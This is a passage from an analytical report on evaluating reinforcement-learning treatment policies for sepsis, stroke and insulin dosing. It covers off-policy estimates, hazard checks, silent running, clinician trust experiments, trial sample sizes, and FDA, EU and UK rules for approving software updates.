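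The evaluation methods differ by more than any of the estimated gains. With the standard reward, FQE and a doubly robust estimator differed by 0.055, eight times the estimated gain. After subtracting the three-month prediction, they differed by 0.007, still twice the remaining gain. The closer agreement suggests that subtracting the prediction made the estimates more stable, which is a good reason to do it.

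Rhee also argues that E-values can miss reward-embedded confounding, because the gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37. That number comes from an unusual conversion, which divides the gain by its standard error and treats the exponential of the result as a risk ratio. A more precise estimate of the same tiny effect therefore gets a higher E-value, and under a different assumption about the standard error, the paper's figure rises to 302. The usual conversion for a continuous outcome uses the effect in standard deviations. The standard deviation of the Rankin grade was 1.7, so the gain was about 0.036 standard deviations. This gives an E-value of roughly 1.2, which is low enough to show that the result was fragile.

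Rhee's conclusion that the study found no reliable improvement is therefore better supported than the explanation for it. The drop is evidence that the original gain depended on how the researcher set up the evaluation, but it doesn't establish a new kind of confounding.

### What a hospital could conclude

A null result for improvement can still help show whether a policy does harm. With both predictions subtracted, the 95% interval for the stroke policy runs from −0.0024 to +0.0075. If we read this as a guarantee, it would limit the loss to the equivalent of between one and two patients in 100 ending up one grade worse, a margin many hospitals might accept.

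The interval does not justify such a guarantee. It comes from 15 estimates, made by splitting the same patients into five parts with each of three random seeds, so it mainly reflects variation between training runs. It does not account for errors that all the runs share, or for bias from an unmeasured confounder. The study also left out about 4,900 patients with no three-month outcome, whose strokes were more severe on average.

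The policy could also harm particular patients even if its average effect is near zero. For patients with an irregular heart rhythm, it recommended anticoagulants, which can cause serious bleeding, much more often than physicians did. A separate filter blocked about 6% of its choices because they broke guideline rules, such as the rule against giving anticoagulants to patients with bleeding in the skull. A hospital could reasonably keep its current prescribing, especially since more than 80% of patients with an irregular heart rhythm already received an anticoagulant.

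OVISS gives a hospital a stronger reason to investigate, because it used death as a common measure and tested the rule in three outside databases. But it compared hours of care that matched the rule with hours that didn't, and a fairly weak confounder could explain the difference. A hospital that adopted the rule in 2025 would have nearly tripled its use of vasopressin. The later trial gives no reason to expect that starting the drug earlier would reduce deaths, but the interval around its result is too wide to establish that earlier treatment is harmless.

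## Testing a learned policy with clinicians and patients

Re-analysing old records cannot settle how patients would fare under a policy, but developers can gather better evidence by running new tests in stages. They can check the policy's doses for obvious dangers, run it on current patients' data without showing clinicians its advice, show clinicians its advice in simulated cases, and finally compare it with usual care in a randomised trial.

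### Hazard checks and silent running

Three of the AI Clinician's developers worked with safety engineers from the University of York on the first kind of check. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards and counted how often clinicians and the policy chose them in MIMIC-III. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

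| Patient's condition | Hazardous treatment | How often clinicians gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Mean arterial pressure and central venous pressure both very low | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose | 37.4% |

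The AI Clinician chose the hazardous treatment less often than clinicians in three of the four situations. In the third row, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision. Across 984,269 data points, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original policy 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929.

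The retrained policy still made 88% as many hazardous recommendations as clinicians, even though the researchers tested it on its training data and used the same definitions of "hazardous" as they had for the penalties. Those definitions depend only on recorded measurements and doses, so a simple filter could have blocked all of these recommendations.

Some of the clinicians' hazardous decisions were probably not mistakes. Clinicians were more likely to leave very low blood pressure untreated in patients with low lactate and little organ failure, who may have been well enough to tolerate it. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that the data still included some patients at the end of life. A policy can therefore score better than clinicians on this test by treating patients whom clinicians had good reason not to treat.

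The study also estimated a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. If survival was still scored as it was in 2018, these values would mean that almost no patients die under the original policy and about half die under clinicians, but fewer than a fifth of the clinicians' patients actually died. The hazard counts are easier to trust because they don't depend on off-policy evaluation.

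In silent running, also called shadow mode, a policy processes the data of current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see its recommendations. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* is the registry entry for XP1, a study of this kind at two London hospital trusts with a recruitment target of 15. Senior intensive-care doctors who were not treating the patients would state the doses they would give, then rate the AI Clinician's doses on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The study would also record how often the necessary data were available and how often the system froze or responded late. An ethics committee gave the study a favourable opinion in January 2022, according to Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*.

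The follow-up study would run the policy in real time on bedside computers. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes four intensive-care units and a target of 64 participants. Researchers would ask doctors whether the suggested dose was appropriate, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically. The planned end date was June 2023, but nobody has updated the entry since February of that year, and the registry now lists XP2's status as unknown. XP1 is still listed as recruiting. Imperial does not appear to have published results from either study.

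Studies of this size can find technical faults and common errors, but not rare ones. If the policy made no unsafe recommendation for any of 15 patients, the true share of patients who would receive one could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. With 64 patients, the limit would be about 5%.

Silent running also can't show whether patients would do better under the policy, because they all receive usual care. A year of silent running would produce new records with more reliable timestamps, but researchers would still need off-policy evaluation to estimate the policy's value.

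*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, a protocol from the University of Pennsylvania, describes another check that poses no risk to patients. Clinicians review treatment plans for sepsis and acute lung failure, try to tell which ones came from an AI system, and rate how safe and appropriate the plans seem. This would catch bizarre recommendations. However, a policy that perfectly copied clinicians' recorded habits would pass, and it could still cause extra deaths, as in the earlier drug example.

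### What clinicians do with the advice

In most proposals, a learned policy recommends a dose and a clinician decides what to give. But a guarantee about the policy covers only what would happen if clinicians always followed its recommendations.

Clinicians often don't follow a learned policy's recommendations exactly. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) showed 24 intensive-care clinicians the AI Clinician's recommendations as they worked through real cases. Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout and some relied on it in every case. Others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, or "negotiated", for example by following one part and delaying another. Explanations made clinicians more confident in the advice but didn't seem to change how often they agreed with it. A clinician who accepts the recommended fluid dose but not the vasopressor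 dose gives a combination that neither the policy nor the clinician would have chosen alone, and that an evaluation of the policy does not cover.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Imperial researchers Festor, Nagendran and colleagues also tested whether doctors would catch dangerous advice. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme doses of fluid, vasopressor or both.

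Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The abstract's figure of 92% also includes recommendations for which doctors asked for a senior opinion. That leaves about 6 of the 76 that they neither stopped nor referred to a colleague. Doctors also said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations. When the nurse argued for the unsafe advice, two junior doctors who had planned to stop it changed their minds.

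Doctors who reject a recommendation can still be influenced by it. The researchers measured how far each doctor's dose moved towards the recommended one, from 0 (no change) to 1 (full acceptance), and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. An earlier Imperial experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used real AI Clinician doses for 24 written patient scenarios. Festor and colleagues report that the advice significantly shifted doctors' prescriptions.

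The same policy can help or harm patients overall, depending on which of its advice clinicians follow. Suppose that, compared with usual care, following a policy's advice would prevent 4 deaths per 100 among 80% of patients and cause 8 per 100 among the other 20%. If clinicians always followed it, 1.6 more patients per 100 would survive. If they followed 71% of the good advice and 17% of the bad, as in the Imperial simulation, the gain would rise to about 2.0. But if they followed only a quarter of the good advice, because it was unfamiliar, and three quarters of the bad, because it looked routine, 0.4 more patients per 100 would die.

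The Imperial result is probably close to the best case, because the unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had tested the system on real patients. A learned policy's worst errors may look much more ordinary, such as leaving a slightly low blood pressure untreated in a patient who is about to deteriorate.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied harder cases. Their system finds the 100 moments in past patients' records that most resemble the current case and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them, which leaves it open to the confounding described earlier. For 6,928 patients whose records were not used to build the system, its value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 2.97 points above the clinicians' (95%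 interval, 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, for whom a doctor might most want advice, the estimate was 2.98 points below the clinicians' (−6.24 to 1.38).

The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six complex cases each. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment for each case. The physicians received one of three kinds of advice and handled one case without any.

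| Advice | Physicians who chose a top-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation was worse than the physicians' unaided choices, yet physicians who saw it did at least as well as those without advice. Their apparent improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077), but the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was significant (p = 0.002).

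Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluid dose with a different vasopressor plan. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a surprising recommendation made physicians reassess the patient, and a few physicians wrote that it had, but the evidence is limited. When the advice was poor, treatments one step away were far more likely to be top-rated than treatments further off, so a small move away from the advice tended to lead to a good choice. With only six cases, that pattern may be a coincidence. Physicians also moved towards the exact recommendation about as often when it was poor as when it was good.

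The experiment is still good evidence that evaluating a policy alone can be misleading about its effect in use. A hospital that judged this system by its recommendations in the six cases would have expected it to make decisions much worse, but it did not. The reverse could also happen, as it did with the options to avoid. When the system warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Neither this study nor the Imperial simulation measured patient outcomes.

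### Trials of insulin dosing

Diabetes research has come closest to taking a learned policy all the way from records to patients. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai to train a policy for adjusting insulin doses. One part of the system learned to predict how a patient's glucose would respond. The policy learned by trying out doses against those predictions and by imitating clinicians' past doses, which was meant to keep it within a safe range.

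The researchers first tested the policy on the records of 40 past patients. Its doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians and 0.95 for senior ones. In a second hospital, the panel preferred the policy's plans to the treating physicians' about 65% of the time. Endocrinologists then reviewed the policy's recommendations for 20 current patients.

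In the final step, 16 patients received insulin according to the policy for five days, with physicians free to overrule it. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L between the first and last day, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61% to 86%. No patient had severe low blood sugar. But the trial had no control group, and these patients were in hospital specifically to bring their glucose down. They would probably have improved under any competent daily adjustment of insulin, so the trial showed that the policy was workable but did not establish that it treated patients as well as physicians do.

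In a randomised trial of 149 patients at three Shanghai hospitals, some of the same researchers compared insulin doses recommended by an AI system with doses chosen by senior endocrinologists (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*). Physicians reviewed the system's recommendations each morning and adopted 752 of 760. The main outcome was the share of time over five days in which glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

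The researchers had agreed in advance to call the system non-inferior if they could rule out a loss of 6 percentage points in time in range, or about 86 minutes a day. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in range under the system and 73.6% under the endocrinologists. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to +8.0 points, so the system was non-inferior by this criterion.

The trial succeeded with some luck. The researchers planned for an 80% chance of success if the two groups did equally well, assuming a standard deviation of 12 points between patients. The actual standard deviation was above 16, which cut the chance to about 60%. The result is still valid because the interval reflects the variation they found.

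The trial may not have tested reinforcement learning. Ying and colleagues describe the system as machine learning built on electronic health records, and for its design they cite *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), not the study by Wang and colleagues. It is therefore safer to count the trial as evidence that a dosing system learned from records can match specialists than as a test of the policy Wang and colleagues studied.

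There is little other evidence. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found seven randomised trials, including this one. The technologies ranged from dose calculators to automatic pumps, and one trial had only six participants. None found an increase in severe low blood sugar, but the trials are too small to detect a rare harm. With no severe episodes among 75 patients, the true rate could still be about 4%.

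Insulin dosing is also an easier problem than sepsis treatment. Glucose responds within hours, a sensor can measure it continuously, and a physician can correct a poor dose the next day. The 149 patients were enough because each one provided a detailed measurement, whereas the most important outcome in sepsis is death, which gives only one yes-or-no result per patient.

### How large a sepsis trial would have to be

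A non-inferiority trial of a sepsis policy would compare the death rates of patients treated with and without it. The policy would pass if the upper end of the 95% interval for the increase in deaths were below the agreed margin. If both groups have the same true death rate p, the number of patients needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²

where M is the margin. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a policy whose true loss equals the margin to 2.5%. The 1.28 gives a policy that is exactly as good as usual care a 90% chance of passing. With 30% mortality, the top of the fraction is 10.5 × 0.42 = 4.41.

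| Margin (extra deaths per 100) | Patients per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,900 | 9,800 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| 1 | 44,000 | 88,000 |

This has the same form as the guarantee for learned policies, with the margin as ζ and the 2.5% as δ, but the assumptions differ. Randomisation makes the two groups alike on average in everything, including what clinicians notice but never record, so the trial doesn't need a model of clinicians' choices or a value for Γ.

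A policy can pass and still have caused extra deaths. With 4,900 patients per group, the interval extends about 1.8 percentage points either side of the estimate, so a policy would pass a 3-point margin even if its patients' death rate in the trial was 1.1 points higher than the comparison group's.

The number of patients a trial needs depends heavily on how good the policy really is. With a 3-point margin, the trial needs about 2,700 patients per group if the policy prevents one death per 100 patients, and about 11,000 if it causes one extra death per 100. A trial designed to show a benefit would be of similar size. In the XP1 registry entry, Imperial College London estimates that the AI Clinician could reduce deaths by a tenth. At 30% mortality that is 3 points, and a trial with a 90% chance of detecting it would need about 4,750 patients per group.

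When clinicians ignore a policy's advice, a trial designed to show a benefit is less likely to succeed, but a non-inferiority trial can hide harm. Suppose a policy would cause 4 extra deaths per 100 patients if clinicians always followed it, but they follow it for a random half of patients. The trial would then measure a difference of 2 extra deaths per 100. With a non-inferiority margin of 3 percentage points and 4,900 patients per group, the policy would have a 19% chance of passing, compared with about 0.1% if clinicians always followed it.

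The diluted result would still be correct for a hospital whose clinicians kept ignoring half of the advice. But Wang and colleagues found that endocrinologists adopted more of their system's recommendations after working with it for a while, reaching 77.5% at the second review. A sepsis trial should therefore record which recommendations clinicians followed, and a hospital should be wary of relying on the result if its clinicians later follow many more.

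### Randomising hospitals, and when to stop

Randomising individual patients may not work well when a policy advises doctors, because a doctor who sees its recommendations for one patient may then treat patients in the usual-care group differently. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole wards or hospitals, called clusters. Critical Care Reviews describes a trial of electronic sepsis alerts in which the same algorithm ran on every ward but stayed silent on the control wards. This lets researchers identify comparable patients in both groups.

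Cluster trials need more patients because people treated on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. The sample size must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a cluster. With 200 patients per cluster and ρ of 0.01, the factor is 2.99, so the 4,900 patients per group become about 14,700. Having each hospital alternate between the two strategies, as in the Utah and Idaho vasopressin trial, reduces the number of extra patients needed because each hospital serves as its own comparison.

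In a stepped-wedge trial, all hospitals begin with usual care and switch to the new policy one after another, in random order. This suits a hospital group that intends to introduce the policy everywhere. But patients under the policy are treated later, on average, than patients under usual care, so any general improvement in care can look like a benefit of the policy. If mortality under usual care fell steadily from 30% to 28% during a gradual rollout, the policy's patients would appear to do about 0.7 percentage points better even if the policy had no effect. Analysts can adjust for the trend if they model it correctly. A stepped-wedge trial also ends with every hospital using the policy, which is hard to justify when the trial is meant to find out whether the policy is safe.

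Researchers usually ask an independent committee to review the results during a trial and stop it if patients are coming to harm. The committee can't apply the usual 5% significance test at each review, because with five equally spaced reviews, a policy that makes no difference would have about a 14% chance of producing a significant result at least once. Stopping rules therefore require stronger evidence at early reviews.

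This makes moderate harm difficult to catch early. If a policy caused 3 extra deaths per 100 patients, the difference would typically reach two standard errors only after about 1,900 patients had received the policy, 56 of whom would have died because of it. A rule that required three standard errors would usually not stop the trial until about 4,200 had received it. If the policy caused 10 extra deaths per 100, the difference would typically reach three standard errors after about 400. Committees can react sooner if they also watch for warning signs such as untreated low blood pressure. The four hazards that Festor and colleagues defined could serve as warning signs, and a trial could also block doses that create those hazards from the start.

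Doctors generally consider it ethical to randomise patients when experts are uncertain which treatment is better. Much of sepsis care meets this condition. In the 2026 study by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who received no advice chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same case. Experts are not uncertain about every dose a policy might recommend, so a trial could limit the policy to doses that a reasonable share of clinicians would give. That would make the trial safer, but its result would apply only to the restricted policy.

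Consent is harder to obtain in a septic shock trial than in the insulin trial, where every patient agreed in writing. Many patients with septic shock are too ill to consent, and when a whole hospital is randomised, a patient can't easily choose the other strategy. Researchers would need an ethics committee to approve consent from relatives, consent after the fact or a waiver. If hospitals adopted the policy without a trial, patients would still be exposed to its risks, with no comparison group to show whether it was harming them.

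The margin is also an ethical choice. A small loss of glucose control may be acceptable if a system frees scarce endocrinologists for other patients. It is much harder to tell patients with sepsis that a hospital would accept up to 3 more deaths per 100 for convenience. A sepsis policy would need either a very small margin, which requires a very large trial, or a realistic prospect of saving lives.

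## What regulators require, and what they could ask of an updated policy

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom do not require a developer to prove that an updated treatment policy is no worse than standard care. Depending on the regulatory route, their regulators ask whether a device's benefits outweigh its risks, whether it resembles a device already on the market, or whether a new version performs as well as earlier ones. A policy could pass any of these tests and still do worse than the clinicians it advises. Some treatment software in the US needs no authorisation.

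No authorised product appears to have learned its treatment policy from hospital records, although public summaries don't always explain how a developer built its software. Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja report in *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care* that most AI systems in critical care predict events such as sepsis or kidney injury without recommending treatment. They regard existing reinforcement learning studies as sources of hypotheses that need prospective testing before clinical use. Any account of how regulators would handle such a policy therefore rests partly on inference from their general rules.

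### When treatment advice counts as a device

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on the exemption, the agency explains the four conditions that software has to meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as a series of repeated readings from a monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information of the kind clinicians use in caring for patients.
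3. It supports a health professional's decision without issuing a specific treatment directive.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A policy like the AI Clinician would probably fail three of the four conditions. It uses repeated measurements, and FDA treats hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern. It recommends a specific dose. It also advises on urgent decisions. FDA considers this incompatible with the fourth condition because clinicians under pressure have too little time to check the reasoning and tend to over-rely on automated suggestions. An alarm that detects sepsis from a patient's record is a device for similar reasons.

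Slower decisions are harder to classify. One program that FDA lists as potentially exempt reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and offers several options for intravenous fluid. Lee and colleagues' diuretic policy also gives advice once a day, and a developer could present that advice as a ranked list of options. A developer could do the same with the stroke policy, which chooses among six drug combinations at discharge. FDA may choose not to enforce its requirements even when software gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

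*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that FDA still has not explained when a decision is time-critical. The patients in the diuretic study were in hospital with acute shortness of breath, so a developer and the agency could reasonably disagree about whether the morning decision is time-critical.

The exemption depends more on disclosure than on evidence about outcomes. FDA recommends that developers describe their data, methods and validation results in plain language. One of its examples is a program that ranks depression treatments by the results of clinical studies. The program counts as a device because users cannot see the full studies or which ones best match the patient, a problem the developer could fix by disclosing more. But disclosure does little to protect against confounding. In the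 earlier example of a helpful drug, a clinician could confirm that the software had analysed the records correctly and still wrongly withhold the drug.

### Three routes to the US market

Software that counts as a device usually reaches the US market by one of three routes.

| Route | When it applies | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on the market | The new device has the same intended use, and any technical differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness |
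| De Novo classification | No similar device exists, and the risk is low to moderate | General rules, with special requirements if needed, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | Valid scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |

A 510(k) submission compares one device with another. If the first product did slightly worse than clinicians working alone, an equivalent product could too. The first learned policy for sepsis would have no similar device to cite, so it would need one of the other two routes.

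Under US regulations, reasonable assurance of safety means that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. The FDA can ask for a randomised trial to establish this, and it probably would for a policy that sets vasopressor doses. But the regulations also accept some weaker kinds of evidence, and they don't specify a margin ζ or an error rate δ for doing worse than usual care.

### Hospital records as evidence

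In *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025), FDA accepts routine hospital data for some purposes, including developing algorithms, monitoring AI devices and even providing the main clinical evidence for authorisation. FDA says the guidance does not change the standard of evidence.

The data have to be relevant and reliable. Relevant records include the treatment, the outcome and the factors that may affect either, and they reflect current practice. Reliability depends on how the hospital collected the data, how much is missing and whether a reviewer can trace an entry to its source. FDA also recommends writing the study protocol and analysis plan before analysing the data. For a learned policy, this would make it harder for developers to try several rewards or estimators and report only the most favourable result.

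Unlike records of a device already in use, records that predate a learned policy include no patients treated under it, though some patients' treatment may have happened to match it. Comparisons can also lose many patients. In an FDA example, 10% of patients received a device, and matching each of them to one patient who did not discards about 89% of the comparison group. The loss can be larger for a sequence of decisions, as in the earlier 18-decision example.

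Morgan Lewis' *Awash in Data* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that developers may no longer have to supply individually identifiable source data for certain device submissions. This makes it easier to use large de-identified databases such as MIMIC. It may also make errors harder to trace, because a reviewer who suspects that a nurse charted a dose late may be unable to check the original record.

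The rules for studies depend partly on whether the research affects care. Analysing existing records of a marketed device generally doesn't require an investigational device exemption, which is FDA's permission to test a device on patients. A study may need one if collecting the data would influence treatment. By that logic, running a policy silently, with its recommended vasopressor doses hidden from clinicians, should face fewer obstacles than a trial in which clinicians see them.

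### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no comparable exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Under its Rule 11, software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa, or in class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, or in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A vasopressor policy would probably be in class III. A notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices, would have to assess it before sale.

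Class III devices generally need a clinical investigation, a study in patients. The manufacturer must show an acceptable balance of benefit and risk given the current state of the art, and consider the alternative treatments available. These rules come closer to requiring a comparison with usual care than the US rules do, but they do not require a randomised trial or a set margin. For an updated device, the manufacturer can rely on its earlier evidence instead of running a new investigation if that evidence is sufficient and the notified body agrees that the modified device is equivalent to one the manufacturer already sells.

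The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in medical devices that need a notified body's assessment, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028. Under the Act, a system that keeps learning after release can change without a new assessment if the developer specified the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. The Act does not limit how much worse than usual care a treatment policy may be.

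The UK's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has been revising rules derived from older EU law. Those rules put much medical software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products. The MHRA's programme includes the AI Airlock, in which developers and regulators jointly test ways of assessing AI products, and a national commission set up in 2025 to advise on new rules. In 2023 the MHRA also agreed principles for planned updates with the FDA and Health Canada. The principles call for limited changes backed by evidence, but not for proof that each version is at least as good as usual care.

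### Approving updates in advance

Retraining a policy on new records may change the dose it recommends for thousands of patients. In the US, a significant change to a device normally needs a new submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the developer get permission for specified changes when FDA first authorises the device.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a developer with an authorised plan does not need a new application for each change the plan covers.

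FDA wants plans to contain a small number of specific changes that the developer can test. The intended use has to stay the same. The protocol should set pass criteria in advance, keep test data separate from training data, and compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. A version that fails should not be released. If a developer ignores the plan, FDA can treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell. The agency will also consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that developers set limits on those updates.

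One of FDA's hypothetical examples resembles a learned treatment policy. A program recommends ventilator settings, and its developer retrains it for a group of patients who were too rare in the original data. The developer checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and adverse events, using limits from the plan, and then updates the program only at the hospitals concerned. FDA does not explain how the developer would learn the outcomes of recommendations that no patient had yet received, the problem off-policy evaluation tries to solve.

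Comparing each update with the original device limits gradual decline, but does not compare it with usual care. When a developer seeks 510(k) clearance by comparison with a product that has a change control plan, US law requires a comparison with the version before any changes under the plan. But the reference can still change, because once FDA clears an updated version in a later submission, that version can serve as the reference for other devices.

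### How small losses add up

Suppose 79% of patients survive under the first version of a policy, and an update passes if it lowers survival by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. Five updates could each pass and together lower survival to 74%, which means five more deaths per 100 patients.

Drugs can get gradually worse if each new one only has to be almost as good as the last, a problem drug researchers call bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same danger in software, where it is greater because developers can change a program quickly and often. The paper also warns that companies have modified medical products to hinder competitors, extend patents or sell a supposedly improved version, so a regulator can't assume that every update is meant to help patients.

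Comparing every version with the original prevents the five-point loss. With a one-point margin, no version with survival below 78% could pass, apart from statistical errors. But under this rule alone, if the second version raised survival to 83%, a third version could lose that improvement and still pass at 78%. FDA's approach of comparing each update with both the original and the latest version makes such a drop harder, although survival could still fall from 83% one point at a time.

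Feng and colleagues define an acceptable update as one that is better on at least one measure and not worse on any other by more than a margin. This suits a test with several measures of accuracy, but with a margin of one percentage point, each update to a treatment policy could lower survival by that much if it shortened stays in intensive care. A regulator would need to decide whether any such trade is acceptable, and to limit the total loss across updates.

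Repeated testing separately raises the risk that a harmful update will pass. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a harmful update, a developer who submits five harmful updates has up to a 23% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the tests are independent. With 20 updates, the chance rises to 64%. Splitting a 5% allowance across the tests keeps the total chance at or below 5%. Five tests, for example, can use 1% each. If nobody knows how many updates there will be, the first test can use 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on.

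Dividing the 2.5% error allowance among five updates would require more patients. In the earlier non-inferiority trial with a three-point margin, the number per group would rise from 4,900 to about 6,900 for each trial. Feng and colleagues reduce this increase with alpha-investing, in which each successful test restores part of the allowance. In their simulations, performance regularly declined under approval rules with no overall limit on errors. Their two error-controlling procedures limited the decline and still approved most of the useful updates that simpler rules would have approved.

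These results don't apply directly to treatment policies, because Feng and colleagues studied software that makes predictions and excluded software that prescribes treatment. A developer can run two versions of a diagnostic program on the same patients and see which is right more often, but can't compare two treatment policies this way because each patient can receive only one version's treatment.

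Releasing a policy also makes its successor harder to evaluate, because the more closely clinicians follow the first version, the fewer patients receive any other treatment. Suppose clinicians used to give a certain dose to 20% of similar patients. The first version recommends a different dose, and clinicians now follow it 95% of the time. If the second version recommends the earlier dose, at most 500 of the next 10,000 such patients will have received it, compared with 2,000 before the release.

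Feng and colleagues also assumed that the patient population stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses changing populations and explains that earlier methods guarantee their error rates only if the distribution of the data does not change. A fixed standard has a related weakness because usual care may improve, so it is better to fix the margin and compare each version with usual care at the same hospitals over the same period. This requires some patients to continue receiving usual care.

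### A possible file for an updated policy

Regulators could ask developers to submit a standard file of evidence with each update. The table sets out one proposal for this file, but nobody has tested whether it would stop harmful updates without blocking too many good ones.

| Part of the file | What it would contain | Reason to hold back the update |
|---|---|---|
| Timing audit | The inputs to a sample of recommendations, checked against the original chart times | The policy used information that clinicians did not yet have |
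| Overlap | The effective sample size for the whole policy and for each changed recommendation | Few similar patients received the newly recommended treatment |
| Lower bound | The lowest plausible difference from the clinician baseline, estimated on patients not used to choose the policy | The possible loss exceeds the margin |
| Hidden confounding | The Γ at which the claim of no harm fails | Clinicians know of an unrecorded factor that could be that strong |
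| Subgroups | Results for groups named in advance and for patients whose treatment would change | One group does worse, or its result is too uncertain |
| Silent running | Advice on current patients, with clinicians' ratings and a count of technical failures | Clinicians find dangerous advice, or far more recommendations change than expected |
| Trial | Results, or a written reason for not running one | The reason depends on an analysis that modest confounding could overturn |
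| Monitoring | Warning limits, a person with authority to stop the policy, and a version to return to | The hospital could not detect harm or reverse the update |

The lower bound would be the hardest requirement to meet. In the earlier example, even with records of 20,000 patients, the lower bound was seven points below the clinicians' survival rate. A regulator that enforced this requirement strictly would reject almost every sepsis policy tested only on records. That may be right for a first version, but it would also block small corrections to a policy that had already done well in a trial.

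For small updates, a simpler limit on the harm requires no model of the disease. Suppose silent running shows that an update would change the advice for 2% of patients, and that 30% of those patients die under the current version. The update could cause at most 1.4 extra deaths per 100 patients overall, which would happen if everyone else in that group died. This limit holds regardless of confounding, provided the count is accurate and the change doesn't affect anyone else's care.

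This limit bounds only the average outcome across all patients, so the file would still need evidence about those whose treatment changes. The limits also add up, so five updates that each affect a different 2% of patients could together cause up to seven extra deaths per 100 patients. A developer should therefore count every change since the last version that did well in a trial.

The OVISS vasopressin rule is a useful test case, although it was a new rule rather than an update. A file would have shown how few patients received vasopressin in the recommended hour, how weak a confounder could explain the lower mortality, and how much the result depended on the length of the time steps. These are good reasons to ask for a trial, and the later trial of starting vasopressin sooner found no benefit. However, this is only one case, chosen with hindsight, so it is little evidence that the file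 works.

A better test would use policies whose effects are known from simulators or trials, including some harmful ones. Researchers could prepare a file for each policy and ask reviewers who don't know the results to accept or reject the policy. The number of harmful policies accepted and good ones rejected would show which parts of the file are worth the effort. Developers would also have to write their plans in advance and use new test patients for each update. The FDA already asks how developers will avoid learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly.

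### Monitoring after release

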